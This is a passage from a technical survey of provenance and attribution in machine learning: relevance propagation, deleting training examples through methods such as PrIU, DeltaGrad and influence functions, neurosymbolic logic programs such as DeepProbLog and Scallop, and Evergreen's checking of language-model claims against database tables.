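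In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) keep the real numbers as the semiring and treat relevance like a probability that can be negative. The relevance of all paths adds up to 1, and the relevance of any set of neurons is the sum over the paths that pass through all of them. In the running network with inputs of 3 and 4, x₁ has a total relevance of 0, but its joint relevance is 0.25 with h₁ and −0.25 with h₂. The joint scores therefore show the routes that cancel in the total. The researchers used joint scores to find interacting groups of channels in VGG-16.

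*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes backward attribution as a game between two players who choose routes through the network. A temperature setting controls how strongly they prefer the largest contribution. At 1, the game reproduces the αβ-rule. At 0.5, the game squares each contribution before dividing relevance, so the contributions 3 and 2 to h₁ give shares of 9/13 and 4/13 instead of 3/5 and 2/5. Lower temperatures bring the division closer to winner-takes-all. Unlike the Viterbi version, this approach concentrates relevance while keeping the shares' total at 1. It also applies to vision transformers, where one variant located objects better than every method it was compared with.

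*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) imposes conservation from the start by treating the choice of messages as an optimisation problem in which relevance must balance at every node. Different versions of the problem give different propagation rules, all of which conserve relevance.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

No semiring version for transformers seems to have followed. In *Moving Beyond Simple Relevance Scores Toward Richer Explanations of Neural Network Behavior*, a February 2026 interview from the Tsukuba Institute for Advanced Research, Saha suggests semirings for sets of features or causal relationships but describes only the experiments from the 2025 paper.

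Real-valued LRP, by contrast, has been applied to language models. *RelP* (2025) uses it to find circuits, and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses it to build attribution graphs. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) applies it to Google's Gemma-4 with the normalisation factors held fixed. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines rules for individual tensor operations rather than whole layers, so new architectures need no special rules. A semiring version could use the same design, which resembles the fixed rule for each operator in a database.

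Transformers need additional rules because the standard ones do not properly handle softmax, layer normalisation or the multiplication of two traced values, as *AttnLRP* (2024) explains. For a product, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each factor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that this breaks the rewriting requirement. For example, in the product 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, the three numbers receive relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the first two are multiplied first, but 12, 6 and 6 if the last two are. Deleting any of the three lowers the output by 24 in both cases.

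Provenance polynomials keep a product as a single joint term. With tokens p, q and r, the annotated product is pqr⊗24 in either order, and setting any token to zero correctly gives 0. LRP, by contrast, has to divide the joint term among its factors, and the result depends on the order of the divisions. In the semiring version, a threshold above one half would reject both factors of every product, even though the product depends on both.

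You and colleagues also compared each word's relevance in BERT with the effect of removing that word from a film review. For single sentences, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with these effects. Holding the attention weights fixed, so that no relevance passes through softmax, raised this to 0.52. For longer reviews, the correlation was 0.25 with AttnLRP and 0.26 with fixed attention weights.

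## Tracing a trained model to its training examples

Gradients and relevance scores explain an output in terms of a finished model's inputs and components. But the model's weights come from training, which is a long calculation over a table of examples. If each example had a token and training carried the tokens through its calculations, each weight would have an expression showing how the examples produced it. Setting an example's token to zero in that expression would give the weight that training would have produced without that example.

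### Training as a repeated query

*Gradient descent*, the usual training method, measures the model's error with a number called the *loss*. Each step calculates a gradient for every example, which describes how the loss on that example changes with the weights. It then adds up the gradients and moves the weights a small way in the direction that lowers the loss. The *learning rate* sets the size of the move. Each step resembles a database query that joins the examples to the current weights, computes a value for each example and totals the values. Training repeats this query, using each result as an input to the next step.

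Take a model with a single weight w that always predicts w. (Its only input is the constant 1.) It has two training examples, with labels 16 and 32 and tokens p and q. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for a label y is w − y. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of ¼, the first two steps are:

- w₁ = 0 + ¼·(16 + 32) = 12
- w₂ = 12 + ¼·(4 + 20) = 18

Further steps bring w closer to 24, the average label.

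*PrIU* puts an example's token on both its inputs and its label. Each gradient multiplies an input by another input or by a label, so the tokens appear squared:

w₁ = p²⊗4 + q²⊗8

w₂ = p²⊗8 + q²⊗16 + p⁴⊗(−1) + p²q²⊗(−3) + q⁴⊗(−2)

With both tokens set to 1, the second line gives 18. Setting q = 0 leaves 7, and training on the first example alone also gives 4 after the first step and 7 after the second. Setting p = 0 leaves 14, which matches training on the second example alone. The joint term p²q² arises because each example's gradient in the second step depends on a weight that both examples set in the first.

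Deletion is exact here because the update for *linear regression*, which predicts a weighted sum of the inputs, uses only sums and products. With many weights, the same calculation uses annotated matrices. (Most training averages the gradients instead of adding them, so *PrIU* recounts the examples after a deletion.)

### Why the expression keeps growing

The coefficient of p² is 4 after one step and 8 after two, and it rises by 4 in every later step, even though w itself settles at 24. *PrIU* proves that annotated weights need not converge when ordinary weights do. They do converge, on average over the random choice of examples in each step, if p² counts as p. The expression for w₂ then shortens to 7p + 14q − 3pq, and further training brings it to

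16p + 32q − 24pq.

This gives 16 or 32 with one example and 24 with both. Ignoring repeated use of an example does not affect the results of deletion. The resulting expression depends only on which examples are present, like the one for a ReLU network, so it can require 2ⁿ terms for n examples.

*PrIU* therefore never stores the expression. In linear regression, a training step depends on the examples only through two sums, one of inputs multiplied by inputs and one of inputs multiplied by labels. In the example, these sums are 2 and 48, and the step replaces w with w − ¼(2w − 48). Deleting the example labelled 32 subtracts 1 from the first sum and 32 from the second, so the step becomes w − ¼(w − 16), which gives 4 and then 7. The tokens justify the subtraction, but the program doesn't compute with them. It saves the sums during training, subtracts the deleted examples' contributions, and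 replays the steps.

Each training step usually uses a small *mini-batch* of B examples. With m inputs per example and d deleted examples per batch, a replayed step takes time proportional to m² + dm, compared with (B − d)m for retraining, so replaying saves time when m is much smaller than B. For larger m, *PrIU* compresses each saved matrix to its r most important directions, which reduces the time to (r + d)m but introduces a small error. A faster version, PrIU-opt, assumes that a deletion doesn't change the main directions of the data, and its error grows as more examples are deleted. Only the uncompressed method for linear regression is exact.

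Some models can have examples deleted without replaying their training. *Amnesia* (Schelter, 2020) describes how to delete users' data from models that have a direct formula, including ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In the two-example model, the formula without a penalty gives 48/2 = 24, and deleting the second example changes this to 16/1 = 16. With m inputs, an update takes time proportional to m², regardless of the number of training examples. Schelter excludes gradient descent because each step depends on all the examples and earlier results.

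### Logistic regression and frozen slopes

*Logistic regression* predicts a yes-or-no answer by passing a weighted sum x through the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped function equal to 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The sigmoid also appears in the gradient, where it prevents exact tracing. *PrIU* replaces the curve in the gradient, f(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with a million short line segments between −20 and 20. Each segment has the form ax + b, so the update again consists of sums and products.

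However, the line for each example at each step was chosen in the original run, with all the examples present. This is the same shortcut as freezing a ReLU gate. Suppose an example had x = 2 at some step, where f is 0.119 and its slope is −0.105. If a deletion changes the weights so that x is 1, the saved line gives 0.224, but the true value is 0.269.

The error bounds depend on Δx, the length of a line, and ρ, the fraction of examples deleted. Without deletions, the expected weights differ from the true ones by at most a constant times (Δx)². After a deletion, the bound has three terms, proportional to ρΔx, ρ² and (Δx)². With a million lines, Δx is 0.00004, so the ρ² term dominates for all but the smallest deletions. This term comes from the frozen choice of lines, and shorter lines would not reduce it.

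### How PrIU compares with retraining

The researchers tested *PrIU* on six datasets: processor running times (SGEMM), forest cover (Cov), simulated particle collisions (HIGGS), news text (RCV1), heartbeats, and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They corrupted between 0.01% and 20% of the training examples, trained a model, and then deleted the corrupted examples. The speed-ups were largest when they deleted only a small share of the data.

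| Dataset | Model | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SGEMM | Linear | Up to about 100 times |
| Cov, batches of 10,000 | Logistic | Up to about 23 times |
| Cov, batches of 200 | Logistic | Up to about 6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic | About 2.6 times |
| RCV1 | Logistic | About 10% |

RCV1 gains little because most of its inputs are zero. Retraining can skip the zeros, but compressed matrices generally have none to skip. The times also exclude the work of saving the sums during the original training. Memory use was usually no more than about five times that of ordinary training, but it was 34 times for CIFAR-10.

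Even when 20% of the data was deleted, the updated models had exactly the same accuracy on held-out examples as retrained ones. This is limited evidence that the models were similar, because the accuracies (48.76% for Cov, 52.99% for HIGGS and 82.78% for heartbeats) were almost exactly the shares of the most common class in those datasets. A model that ignored its inputs could have scored as well. Comparing the weights is a better test, and their cosine similarity to the retrained weights was at least 0.979 for every logistic model in the comparison.

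### DeltaGrad: replay without tokens

Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, extended the replay to any model trained by gradient descent. During the original training, the algorithm saves the weights and the total gradient at every step. To delete some examples, it runs through the steps again as follows:

1. Start from the saved total gradient.
2. Correct it for the difference between the new weights and the saved ones, using an estimate of the loss's curvature.
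3. Subtract the gradients of the deleted examples, computed at the new weights.
4. Move the weights.

In the two-example model, the saved gradient at w₁ = 12 is −24. Without the example labelled 32, the first step leads to w = 4 instead. The curvature is 2, so the corrected total gradient at w = 4 is −24 + 2·(4 − 12) = −40. The deleted example contributes 4 − 32 = −28 of this. Removing its contribution leaves −12, which moves the weight from 4 to 7, the same result as retraining without that example.

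The correction is exact in this case because the curvature is constant. For other losses, DeltaGrad estimates the curvature from how gradients differed between the two runs in earlier steps. It also computes the full gradient exactly during an initial period and at regular intervals afterwards, which keeps errors from building up.

Wu and colleagues gave up the annotations. Their method produces no expression in tokens, so nobody can substitute other values into it or combine it with the provenance of another calculation. The method meets only the deletion requirement of the four, and only approximately, and each new set of deletions needs its own replay. In return, it needs only ordinary gradients from the model.

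If r of n training examples are deleted, retraining typically changes the weights by an amount proportional to r/n. Wu and colleagues prove that their method's error shrinks faster than r/n as the deleted share gets smaller. The proof assumes a *strongly convex* loss, which curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so has a single minimum.

In tests that deleted up to 1% of the data, the algorithm updated logistic regression models 1.6 to 6.5 times as fast as retraining, and the resulting weights differed from the retrained ones by less than 0.0001. For a neural network with 300 hidden ReLU units, trained on handwritten digits, it was only about 1.4 times as fast. The loss of such a network is not convex, so the algorithm used the shortcut only where the loss appeared locally convex. It computed full gradients for the first quarter of training and at every second step after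 that.

### ProvQML: a record of every step

In *ProvQML*, Akinwale and Lee (2026) write training by gradient descent as a recursive SQL query, which refers to its own earlier result. One part of the query computes a prediction for each example, another adds up the gradients, and a third updates the weights. The system runs on Apache Spark, a platform for computing on many machines.

The system keeps two kinds of provenance. *Local provenance* records each example's prediction, its contribution to the gradient, and the total gradient in one step. *Global provenance* collects these records over all steps.

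The worked example uses census data on income, reinterpreted as loan decisions. The first customer is 46, and the six attribute values, including age, add up to 1,833. Every weight starts at 0.01, so the weighted sum is 18.33 and the sigmoid gives a prediction extremely close to 1. The correct label is 1, so this customer contributes only about −0.0000005 to the gradient for age. Over all customers, that gradient totals 288, which changes the weight for age from 0.01 to −0.4717. After 100 steps, the weight is 15.45.

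These records contain numbers from before and after the sigmoid but no algebraic expression for what happens inside it, so the provenance is a log rather than a polynomial. Akinwale and Lee prove that the system computes the same weights as the original query and records the intermediate values correctly. They do not prove that removing an example's records gives the result of training without it, and in general it doesn't. In the two-example model, the example labelled 16 moves the weight by 4 and then 1, while the one labelled 32 moves it by 8 and then 5. Removing the second example's records leaves 5, but retraining without that example gives 7, because the first example would have moved the weight further in the second step.

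Akinwale and Lee tested five algorithms: linear regression, two versions of it that penalise large weights (lasso and ridge), logistic regression, and support vector machines, which look for a boundary between two classes. The four datasets covered incomes, bicycle rentals, spam emails and spam web pages. Training while recording provenance took up to five times as long as training the same models in Radlog, a system that doesn't record it. In the slowest case, logistic regression on the spam emails took 273 seconds instead of 54.

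The log also takes up a lot of space, since 52,000 stored values over 100 steps produce 5.2 million records. For the spam web pages, the system had enough memory to complete 100 steps on only a quarter of the data. The system doesn't yet support neural networks, whose layers would require a deeper chain of recursive queries.

### Derivatives as provenance

*LAMP* (Ma, Aafer and colleagues, 2017) uses derivatives instead of a log to trace the outputs of graph algorithms such as PageRank, which repeatedly updates each node's score from the scores of the nodes that link to it. Like training, these algorithms mix all their inputs over many steps. A plain list of sources soon becomes useless. In a Twitter graph with 96,401 nodes, ten steps linked the average score to 32,593 inputs. The derivative of an output with respect to each starting value shows which of these inputs matter.

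In one case, an account on the Chinese social network Weibo ranked in the top 50 despite having fewer than 200 followers. LAMP traced most of the account's score to a single obscure follower. Some of that follower's links had negative weights, so a sum that the algorithm divides by was close to zero, which multiplied the follower's influence.

Ma and colleagues also address conditions that a change in the input could flip. If the derivative suggests that a small change would flip a condition, the system starts a second process to follow the other branch, then compares the outputs. This avoids the error of frozen gates and was practical because flips were rare. Allowing inputs to vary by 40% caused only 20 splits across all the test data. Training a ReLU network, however, involves a condition for every unit, example and step, so the number of branches could quickly become unmanageable.

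To check the derivatives, the researchers changed inputs by 10% and reran the programs. The observed rates of change differed from the computed ones by about 0.00001 or less on average. This supports the method for small changes, but deleting an item changes it by 100%. In the two-example model, let u scale the gradient of the example labelled 32. After two steps the weight is 7 + 13u − 2u². The derivative at u = 1 is 9, which predicts a weight of 18 − 9 = 9 without the example, but setting u = 0 gives the correct weight of 7.

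### Influence functions

An *influence function* applies the same idea to a fully trained model. It estimates how the weights would change if one example were removed, without going back through the training steps. The estimated change is H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of that example's loss at the trained weights and H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. In the two-example model, the trained weight w is 24, H is 2, and the gradient for the label 32 is 24 − 32 = −8. The estimated change is −8/2 = −4, which gives a weight of 20 without that example, while retraining gives 16.

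The estimate is too small because H still includes the deleted example. For this model with n examples, deleting k of them produces an estimate that is (n − k)/n of the true change. With 100 examples, the estimate is 99% of the true change when one is deleted and 80% when twenty are deleted. In other models, the curvature also changes as the weights move, which adds error.

*PrIU* extended influence functions to groups of examples and compared the extended functions with retraining after deleting 20% of the data. In the table, similarity is the cosine similarity to the retrained weights.

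| Dataset | Accuracy, retraining and PrIU-opt | Accuracy, influence function | Similarity, PrIU-opt | Similarity, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cov, batches of 200 | 48.76% | 36.93% | 0.992 | 0.624 |
| HIGGS | 52.99% | 47.99% | 0.979 | −0.040 |
| Heartbeats | 82.78% | 74.34% | 1.00 | 0.143 |

The influence function was up to ten times as fast as PrIU-opt, but for HIGGS its weights pointed in a direction unrelated to the correct one. This was a severe test because influence functions are meant for single deletions, and the experiment removed a fifth of the data, all of it corrupted. The results suggest that adding up influences across a large group can be unreliable, but they don't measure accuracy for one ordinary example.

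Large models make both the estimate and its validation harder. The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods approximate it. Leave-one-out retraining would be a direct check, but Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025), in *Provenance Networks*, call it infeasible. The effect of one example can also be smaller than the effect of changing the random seed.

A more practical check is to train a set of models on random subsets of the data. For each model, researchers add up the scores of the examples in its subset and compare this prediction with the model's actual output. A high rank correlation shows that the scores order the subsets well by their effect, but the scores may still be wrong about any particular deletion. Even this check needs many training runs, so for large language models it is usually limited to smaller versions or to *fine-tuning*, a short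 additional round of training.

### Order, momentum and nonconvex loss

Suppose the two-example model trains on one example at a time, with a learning rate of ½. If the label 16 comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 8 and then to 20. If 32 comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 16 and stays there. Deleting the example labelled 32 leaves a weight of 8 either way, so that example's effect on the weight is 12 in the first order and 8 in the second.

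Annotated values can trace either order exactly. With p² counted as p, the results are 8p + 16q − 4pq and 8p + 16q − 8pq. But the result of a rerun is well defined only once the order is fixed, just as deleting an input is well defined only once a baseline is chosen. *PrIU* and DeltaGrad are both compared with a rerun that uses the original batches without the deleted examples. A company that retrained from scratch would normally shuffle the data again and get a different model.

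*Momentum* makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. A typical rule keeps a running total, shrinks it by a fixed factor in each step, adds the new gradient, and moves the weights by a multiple of the result. This involves only sums and products, so it doesn't prevent exact tracing in linear regression. But a deleted example still affects the running total in later batches that don't contain it, so a replay has to correct the total as well as the weights. Adam, a widely used training method, also divides by a running measure of gradient size, so the calculation is no longer polynomial.

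A nonconvex loss causes the most serious problem, because one example can determine where training ends up. Suppose a model predicts ReLU(w), w starts at 1, and the learning rate is ½. The first example has the label −5, and all later ones have the label 4. The first gradient is 1 − (−5) = 6, which moves w to −2. The unit is now off, so all later gradients are 0 and the model keeps predicting 0. Without the first example, w moves to 2.5, then 3.25, and approaches 4.

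Deleting this example therefore changes the prediction from 0 to 4. But a derivative-based estimate of its influence is exactly 0, because reducing the example's weight slightly still leaves the unit off. With a strongly convex loss, training would approach the same minimum from either starting point, which is why the error bounds for *PrIU* and DeltaGrad depend on convexity.

### Exact provenance up to the model

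Many training sets are themselves the result of queries. A program might join emails to a table of senders, drop some rows and convert the text to numbers before training starts. Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, trace these steps with provenance polynomials and use a simpler stand-in for the model. Their system, Datascope, handles three common patterns:

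| Preparation step | Provenance of a training example |
|---|---|
| Each source row becomes one example | a |
| Each source row becomes several examples, such as rotated copies of an image | a for every copy |
| Each main row joins one row of a side table | a·b |

If three emails come from the same sender, their training examples have the provenance e₁s, e₂s and e₃s. Setting s = 0 removes all three, exactly as rerunning the program without the sender's row would.

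Some preparation steps use statistics of the whole dataset, such as a column's minimum and maximum, so every example depends on every row. As an approximation, Karlaš and colleagues compute these statistics once and keep them fixed when rows are deleted. Of 500,000 real programs collected from Microsoft, the large majority fitted the first two patterns directly or after this approximation.

The stand-in is a *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which gives a new item the most common label among the training examples most similar to it. It has no weights to train, so a deletion only changes which examples are available. If it uses just the closest example, with token p and label 16, and the next closest has token q and label 32, the prediction is

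p⊗16 + (1 − p)q⊗32.

Deleting the first example changes the prediction from 16 to 32. For n examples, the expression needs only n such terms, one for each example that could be the closest remaining one.

This simple structure allows Karlaš and colleagues to compute each source row's Shapley value, an average of its effect over all subsets of the data, in polynomial time for all three patterns. Datascope was up to 10,000 times as fast as methods that retrain the real model on sampled subsets, and at least as good at finding harmful data in many of the tests. But its scores describe the stand-in rather than the real model, and the researchers expect the stand-in to be a poor substitute when a model relies on global properties of the data, such as the balance between groups. They recommend the slower sampling methods in such cases.

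Kayyam and colleagues instead build something like a nearest-neighbour search into the network. One branch predicts the class of an image, and another identifies a training image that supports the prediction. In a version trained on handwritten digits, the second branch identified 98% of the training images correctly. For a new image, it returns a training image that the network has learned to treat as similar. Retraining without that image might not change the prediction, since thousands of other examples of the same digit would remain.

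## Queries and logic programs that call a neural model

The methods so far try to trace what happens inside a network or during its training. Another option is to treat the network as a black box and trace what a program does with its outputs. The network might recognise a digit or judge a restaurant review, and a query or a set of logical rules then uses the results. If each output enters the program as a source fact with its own token, the rest of the computation is an ordinary query, and provenance polynomials apply to it without change.

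### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) connects neural networks to logic programs by extending ProbLog, a language in which facts have probabilities and rules derive new facts from existing ones. It adds *neural predicates*, facts whose probabilities come from a network's output.

One of their examples adds two handwritten digits. The network looks at each image separately and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The program has a single rule, which derives the sum from the two digits. Let u₀, u₁ and so on be the tokens for the first image showing a 0, a 1 and so on, and let v₀, v₁ and so on be the tokens for the second image. The extended version of the paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), supplies probabilities for two images that show a 0 and a 1. A sum of 1 then has two derivations:

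| First image | Second image | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | u₀v₁ | 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | u₁v₀ | 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.02 |

The provenance polynomial is u₀v₁ + u₁v₀, which gives a probability of 0.50. A sum of 10 has nine terms, from u₁v₉ to u₉v₁.

The same polynomial has a Viterbi score of 0.48, the probability of the most probable derivation. Setting v₁ to 0 leaves 0.02, which is what the program would return without the fact that the second image shows a 1.

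### When derivations overlap

Adding the two terms gives the right probability only because they exclude each other, since the first image cannot be both a 0 and a 1. Another example from the same paper is an alarm that goes off if there is a burglary, with probability 0.1, or an earthquake, with probability 0.2. With tokens b and e, the polynomial is b + e, which evaluates to 0.30. But both events happen together with probability 0.02, and the sum counts that case twice, so the correct probability is 0.28.

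DeepProbLog avoids double counting by treating the provenance as a Boolean expression and rewriting it so that the alternatives exclude each other. For the alarm, one such form is "burglary, or earthquake without burglary", which gives 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28. For larger programs, a compiler does the rewriting and produces a circuit of additions and multiplications. Compiling can be slow, but the circuit can be reused when only the probabilities change. The single-digit addition task needs 19 circuits, one for each sum from 0 to 18.

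### Training the network through the expression

The training data for the addition task gives only the sum for each pair of images, not the individual digits. The network can still learn from these sums because the circuit shows how the probability of the correct sum depends on each of the network's outputs.

Manhaeve and colleagues evaluate the circuit in the *gradient semiring*, which uses the dual numbers described earlier to pair each probability with its derivatives. For u₀v₁ + u₁v₀, the derivative with respect to u₀ is v₁ = 0.6, and the derivative with respect to u₁ is v₀ = 0.2. Ordinary backpropagation then carries these derivatives into the network.

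Suppose the correct sum is 1. The derivation in which the first image is a 0 supplies 0.48 of the total 0.50, or 96%, while the network gave that digit a probability of 80%. Because 96% exceeds 80%, a training step with the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, raises the network's score for 0 on that image and lowers its scores for all other digits, including 1.

The researchers compared this with a network that learned to predict the sum directly from both images.

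| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

The DeepProbLog program includes the rule for addition, so its network needs to distinguish only ten digits rather than a hundred pairs of digits. The trained network also works in other programs, and it reached 93.4% accuracy on sums of two-digit numbers without further training.

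### Tokens that lose their meaning

This kind of training does not force the network to use a symbol as the programmer intended. In one experiment, all three numbers in an addition were images, and the program required only that the third be the sum of the first two. The network soon learned to classify every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. Adding a training term that rewarded varied predictions solved the problem when the term's weight was high enough.

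In another experiment, two networks were given a picture of two coins and trained only on whether the coins showed the same side. Of 100 runs, 56% found no solution, 11% found the intended one, and 33% found another that fitted the labels equally well, for example with heads and tails swapped. Adding ten examples that labelled one coin's side raised the share of runs that found the intended solution to 92%.

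After such a swap, the provenance of "same" is still algebraically correct, but a reader who reads the token as "the first coin shows heads" will misunderstand the explanation.

### Keeping only the most likely proofs

An answer can have too many derivations for exact probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Scallop*, address this by keeping at most k *proofs*, where a proof is a set of input facts that suffices to derive the answer. Their semiring works with sets of proofs:

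- **Plus** merges two sets.
- **Times** combines each proof in one set with each proof in the other, and drops contradictions such as an image that is both a 0 and a 1.

After each operation, Scallop keeps only the k most likely proofs. At the end, it calculates the exact probability that at least one remaining proof holds, so it does not double-count overlaps among those proofs. The error is at most the total probability of the discarded proofs. For the sum of 1 above, keeping one proof gives 0.48 instead of 0.50.

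The saving in time can be large. One question about a photograph required combining the objects in the picture with general knowledge such as "a giraffe is a mammal". The calculation involved 2,619 proofs and took 14 minutes. With k = 3, it involved 39 proofs and took half a second.

With the filter, however, multiplication no longer distributes over addition, so rewriting a program in an equivalent form can change its answer. Suppose x has probability 0.5, y has probability 0.4, and a program derives an answer from "(x or y) and y". This is equivalent to y alone, so the correct probability is 0.4. With k = 1, Scallop keeps x as the best proof of "x or y", combines it with y, and gets 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2. If the programmer writes "(x and y) or y" instead, the best proof is y and the result is 0.4. Huang and colleagues state that the method always keeps the k most likely proofs overall when no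 facts are mutually exclusive, but this example is an exception because both parts of the expression use y.

### Choosing a semiring for training

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) turned the method into a full programming language with recursion, negation and aggregation. The language has 18 built-in forms of provenance, eight of which also compute derivatives. The table shows three of them, along with exact probability, applied to the examples above.

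| Method | Sum is 1 | Alarm goes off |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Add and multiply, with sums capped at 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Maximum and minimum | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Best proof only | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The choice also affects what the network learns. With maximum and minimum, the sum's value of 0.60 comes from a single fact, that the second image is a 1, so only that output has a nonzero derivative. Keeping the best proof gives both of its facts nonzero derivatives. Li and colleagues found that keeping k proofs gave the highest accuracy on six of nine tasks, while add-and-multiply did best on two and maximum-and-minimum on one. They recommend starting with k = 3 and treat the choice as a setting to tune, like a learning rate.

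The next table combines accuracies from the 2021 paper with training times from the 2023 paper. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Digits added | Most proofs for one sum | Accuracy, k = 1 | Accuracy, k = 3 | Accuracy, DeepProbLog | Seconds per epoch, k = 3 | Seconds per epoch, DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 97.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 72 | 21,430 |
| 3 | 75 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 71 | 30,898 |
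| 4 | 670 | 47.1% | 95.5% | none | 77 | timed out |

The network trained reliably on the four-digit task with three proofs, but not with one. Training is slow at larger values of k, and an epoch of this task took 4,329 seconds with k = 10.

The researchers also found mistakes by inspecting Scallop's intermediate facts, and most of the errors came from the networks. In a task about family relationships in short stories, for instance, the language model extracted only 84.7% of the relationships correctly.

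Later work has mainly made such programs faster. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) runs them on graphics processors with a choice of seven semirings. It was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop across eight applications. The gain was smaller for training on Pathfinder, where the task is to decide whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image, and training time fell from 41 hours to 32. Biberstein and colleagues also found that tracking a single proof was enough for many programs. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) instead uses a logic oracle to guide inference, including in DeepProbLog programs.

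### Language models as query operators

Some database systems now let a query call a language model. For example, a filter might keep the reviews that mention service, and an aggregate might summarise thousands of reviews in a paragraph. Such a summary can contain false claims, and the table is often too large for a model to check all at once.

*Evergreen* checks these claims by turning them into queries. For the claim that all McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service, the steps are:

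1. A language model translates the claim into a query.
2. A language model judges whether each review complains about poor service.
3. Ordinary database operators count the complaints for each location and test whether every count is at least 2.
4. The system returns a verdict with citations to individual reviews.

The model's judgements have the same role as the digit probabilities in DeepProbLog, except that each is simply true or false.

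### Citations for true and false claims

The citations come from Grädel and Tannen's provenance for first-order logic. "Or" and "there is" become addition, while "and" and "for all" become multiplication. Before evaluating a sentence, their method moves every "not" inwards until it applies only to individual facts, which have separate tokens for truth and falsehood.

A false sentence has the value 0, which doesn't show why it is false. Its negation is true, so the negation's polynomial shows the reason. For example, suppose a model judges that reviews 1 and 3 praise a restaurant's chicken salad and review 2 does not. The token p₁ records that review 1 praises it, and p̄₂ records that review 2 does not.

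| Claim | Verdict | Polynomial for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some review praises it | true | p₁ + p₃ |
| At least two reviews praise it | true | p₁p₃ |
| Exactly two reviews praise it | true | p₁p̄₂p₃ |
| All three reviews praise it | false | p̄₂ |
| At least three reviews praise it | false | p₁p̄₂p₃ |

One term is enough to justify a verdict, so the system returns only one. For the first claim, it cites whichever of reviews 1 and 3 it reaches first.

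The last two claims mean the same thing for a table of three reviews, but their full citations differ. *Evergreen* describes its complete citations as minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the citation is also a term of the polynomial. They can still include more evidence than a reader needs, since review 2 alone refutes the last claim. The cause is the formula for counting claims, which accounts for every row. (If the system can settle the count early, it cites only the rows it has processed.)

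Setting a token to zero also has a different meaning here, because it withdraws a judgement about a review but leaves the review in the table. If all three reviews praised the salad, the claim "all reviews praise it" would have the provenance p₁p₂p₃. Setting p₂ = 0 makes this product 0, so the claim no longer holds. Deleting review 2 from the table would leave p₁p₃, and the claim would still hold. For "some review praises it", the two operations agree, because a missing review and one without praise both contribute nothing to the sum.

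### How well Evergreen detects false claims

The researchers tested the system on 32 claims, half of them false, about three sets of restaurant reviews and three sets of customer support conversations. Each set had about 1,200 to 3,200 rows. Labelling every row by hand would have taken too long, so the reference answers came from hand-written queries in which three strong language models voted on each judgement. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 104 judgements without seeing the votes and agreed with 98.1% of them.

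The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged claims that are false with the share of false claims that the system flags. For the other approaches, it shows the best-scoring model.

| System | Model | F1 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evergreen without optimisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $15.88 |
| Evergreen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | $5.05 |
| Evergreen | Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | $0.18 |
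| Agent that writes and runs programs | Claude Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | $1.29 |
| Model that reads the rows directly | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | $0.95 |
| Agent that searches for relevant rows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 | $2.84 |

With Claude Opus 4.6, the system caught all 16 false claims and wrongly rejected two true ones. With so few claims, each mistake changes the accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The reference queries also have the same structure as the system's own, which may favour it over the other approaches. In the translation step, every generated query was equivalent to the hand-written one.

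The researchers attribute all remaining errors to wrong judgements about individual rows. Such errors matter most for claims about every row. If a model wrongly flags one review in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it has about an 80% chance of finding at least one false counterexample among 1,609 reviews. The system made a similar error on the true claim that a restaurant's reviews never mention vegan options. It accepted the claim after reading a sample, but rejected it after reading every review.

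When the system samples rows under the test's settings, it can accept an "all" claim once it is 95% confident that at least 95% of the rows satisfy it. For 1,609 reviews, that threshold allows up to 80 exceptions. The citations cover only the sampled rows, so they support the claim but don't give a complete derivation of it.

### What a citation shows

When these systems do not sample or discard proofs, they trace the reasoning over model outputs exactly. The program calculates its verdict from the tokens, and the polynomial describes that calculation. But each token stands for an output the network has already produced. The token u₀ records that the network classified the first image as a 0, and the polynomial contains nothing about which pixels led to that classification. Changing the image would also change all ten digit probabilities, so setting one token to zero cannot predict the effect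 of the change.

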